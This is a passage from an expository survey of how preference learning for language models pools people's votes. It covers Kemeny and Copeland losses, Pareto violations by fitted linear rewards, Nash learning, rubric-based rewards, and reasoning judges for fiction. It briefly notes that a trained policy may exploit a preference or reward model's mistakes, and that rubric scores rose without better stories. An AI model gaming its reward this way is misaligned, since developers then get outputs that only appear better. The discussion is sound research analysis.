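The method also has practical drawbacks. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so the method approximates the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. The proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method also recovers only the order of the utilities, so the developer has to set their scale against the KL penalty.

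If the reward model can give each response any score, fitting it to agree with as many votes as possible amounts to using Kemeny's voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes smooth losses for Kemeny's rule and for Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes. The experiments used synthetic populations, some with cyclic preferences, and five to nine options. With these losses, the developer chooses the voting rule explicitly but still needs a reason for the choice.

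### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

Any method of combining people's preferences should at least give A a higher reward than B if everybody prefers A. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear reward model with the lowest possible loss can violate it. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain why in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, so a violation means that one response can get a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more harmful.

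A version of their simplest example has one voter and three poems. The voter gives wit a weight of 1 and ornament a weight of 0.1.

| Poem | Ornament | Wit | Voter's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

She ranks P first, R second and Q last. Suppose we fit a linear reward with a limit on the total size of its weights. P differs from the other two poems by about one point of ornament, while Q and R hardly differ. The loss is lowest when nearly all the weight goes on ornament, so the fitted reward ranks Q above R, even though the only voter prefers R.

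When there are several voters, their disagreements penalise large weights, which has a similar effect to an explicit limit and makes one unnecessary. Comparisons between very different responses, or along common directions, then have more influence over how the model uses its limited weights.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with fixed width and bounded parameters. They also show that linear rewards can satisfy Pareto optimality, under further assumptions, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so regular, but the result suggests that developers could improve a reward by selecting or reweighting comparisons.

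Hollender and Kraiczy also describe a 2025 result by Procaccia and colleagues, who reweight the Bradley-Terry loss to make it robust to clones (near-copies of a response). The reweighting might not fix the earlier example where adding an overwrought poem changed the ranking of the other two poems, because readers rated the overwrought poem quite differently from the ornate one it imitated.

### A policy that no other policy beats

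Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses no reward. It starts with a model that predicts $p(y \succ y')$, the chance that people prefer response $y$ to $y'$. This model can represent cycles because it never has to give a response a score of its own. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formal goal, which is to find a policy $\pi^*$ that no other policy $\pi$ beats more than half the time:

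$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\; y' \sim \pi}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \pi$$

We can solve this for the cycle that no reward fits, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Let the policy write the three responses with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against an opponent that always writes A, it wins

$$\tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b + \tfrac{2}{3}c = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}(c - b)$$

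of the time, counting identical responses as half a win. This is at least one half only if $c \ge b$. An opponent that always writes B similarly requires $a \ge c$, and one that always writes C requires $b \ge a$. All three conditions hold only if $a = b = c = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Any other opponent is a mixture of these three, so the policy is safe against all of them.

The answer is a mixture of responses. A Bradley-Terry model would instead score A, B and C equally and leave the policy unchanged. If the reference policy wrote A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the trained policy would do the same, and a policy that always wrote C would beat it 64% of the time.

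The proportions depend on the margins. If A beat B 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the policy would write C about 55% of the time and split the rest equally between A and B. C gains because it beats A, which now has a bigger advantage over B.

If training always moves to the response that beats the current one, it cycles from A to C to B and back to A, and never settles on the mixture. Raheja and Pochhi cite an algorithm, EGPO, whose policy does converge to it.

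Hollender and Kraiczy point out that Nash learning's solution matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in 1984. Nash learning therefore removes the reward but still pools people's votes. If one response beats every other response by even a small majority, the policy always produces it. The guarantee also applies to predicted preferences, so a policy may learn to exploit the preference model's mistakes as it would exploit a reward model's.

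The example with the plain, ornate and overwrought poems keeps the same readers and shows how much the outcome depends on the rule. The table leaves out the KL penalty.

| Rule | What the policy writes |
|---|---|
| Borda count (standard Bradley-Terry fit) | Ornate poem |
| Highest average utility | Ornate poem |
| Copeland, Kemeny or the sign estimator | Plain poem |
| Nash learning | Plain poem |
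| Smallest maximum regret | Ornate poem 75% of the time, plain poem 25% |

### Written criteria

All these methods learn from choices without the reasons behind them. A rubric gives reasons in advance as a list of criteria, such as a coherent plot or convincing characters. A language model then judges responses against the list. This requires no new human votes, and anyone can read the criteria.

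A fixed rubric can fail in the same way as a fixed reward model. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to write fiction that scored well on a rubric. The model's scores rose almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently improve in comparisons with the original model's. When they trained on a single criterion, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

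Their method changes the target before this happens. A frozen copy of the original model compares a group of responses in pairs, on one criterion at a time. Each response's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The method adds a new criterion every 100 training steps and gives it half the total weight, while the older ones share the rest.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, against the 25% expected from coin flips. These human judgments are the strongest evidence for the method, because language models graded the other creative writing results. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories 73.9% of the time. On another, three judges gave win rates of 69.3%, 65.4% and 59.2%. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the lowest of these rates and also gave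 the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the original (40.0 against 40.8).

Whoever writes the rubric has a lot of influence. When Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders of the same criteria, the win rate on the second benchmark ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%. The reward is also still a single number, the share of other responses in the group that a response beats. That share is the response's Borda count within the group, so the method again uses this voting rule, with the criteria as voters.

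Comparing responses mattered more for fiction than for health advice. Replacing the comparisons with absolute scores cut the win rate on the first fiction benchmark from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the same change reduced the improvement only from 14.6% to 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can tell fairly reliably whether a response "lists all side effects" without comparing it to others, but not whether its plot is clear.

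### Judges that give reasons

Reasoning reward models learn their standard from people's choices rather than from a written list. *Rewarding Creativity* tested its story judge on 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. The judge agreed with the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model built from the same 32-billion-parameter model and 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet with no special training.

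The advantage carried over to the stories. The researchers trained two policies in the same way, one with each kind of reward, and human evaluators preferred stories from the one trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. In a separate comparison on 300 prompts, people preferred that policy's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time and preferred Gemini's 25.4% of the time, with the rest tied.

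So this judge captures something the conventional model missed, but *Rewarding Creativity* acknowledges that the judge reflects the tastes of particular annotators. Part of the judge's training data came from language models, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all those models agreed. This filter removes unreliable labels, but also many of the pairs on which tastes differ.

In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the judge write its own criteria for each request, which might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. They write in the abstract that the judge aligns closely with expert evaluations, but in the results table they describe the figures, including 80.7% for stories, as agreement with proprietary language models.

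Wei and colleagues also built some of their own views about writing into the reward. A response earns 2 points if the judge prefers it to another response and loses 2 if not. A long text also loses 5 points if the model doesn't write a plan first, and a short one loses 5 if it does. A short poem that the judge prefers therefore scores −3 if the model planned it, less than the −2 for an unplanned poem that the judge rejects. The policy would learn not to plan short poems, even though many poets plan theirs.

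### The case for keeping one number

The alternatives need more computation or data than a conventional reward model. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgements per prompt, or 364 if each pair is judged on 13 criteria. A conventional reward model scores the eight responses in eight quick passes. Personal rewards require data on each user, and Nash learning has to compare pairs of responses throughout training. A single score is also easy to inspect and always gives a ranking.

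It doesn't have to be less accurate either. Xia and colleagues' story model outputs one score and has only 8 billion parameters, yet it beat GPT-4o on their benchmark. Its training data did simplify the problem. For about 30,000 of the 100,000 pairs, the researchers assumed that a person's story is better than a language model's rewrite of it, and they checked this on only 20 samples.

A single score works best where people mostly agree, which can happen even with aesthetic judgements. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared items in pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated items one at a time. The share of these individual ratings that were extreme ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. One score could represent these annotators' shared ranking fairly well, especially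 if the developer learned it from comparisons.

In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the sign estimator beat ordinary RLHF by only about four percentage points. That may not justify a new training method if the remaining errors concern responses that people like almost equally. A developer can check whether they do by asking some labellers the same questions twice. If the labellers disagree with each other strongly, and in the same way both times, a single score will keep favouring some people over others, however many answers the developer collects.
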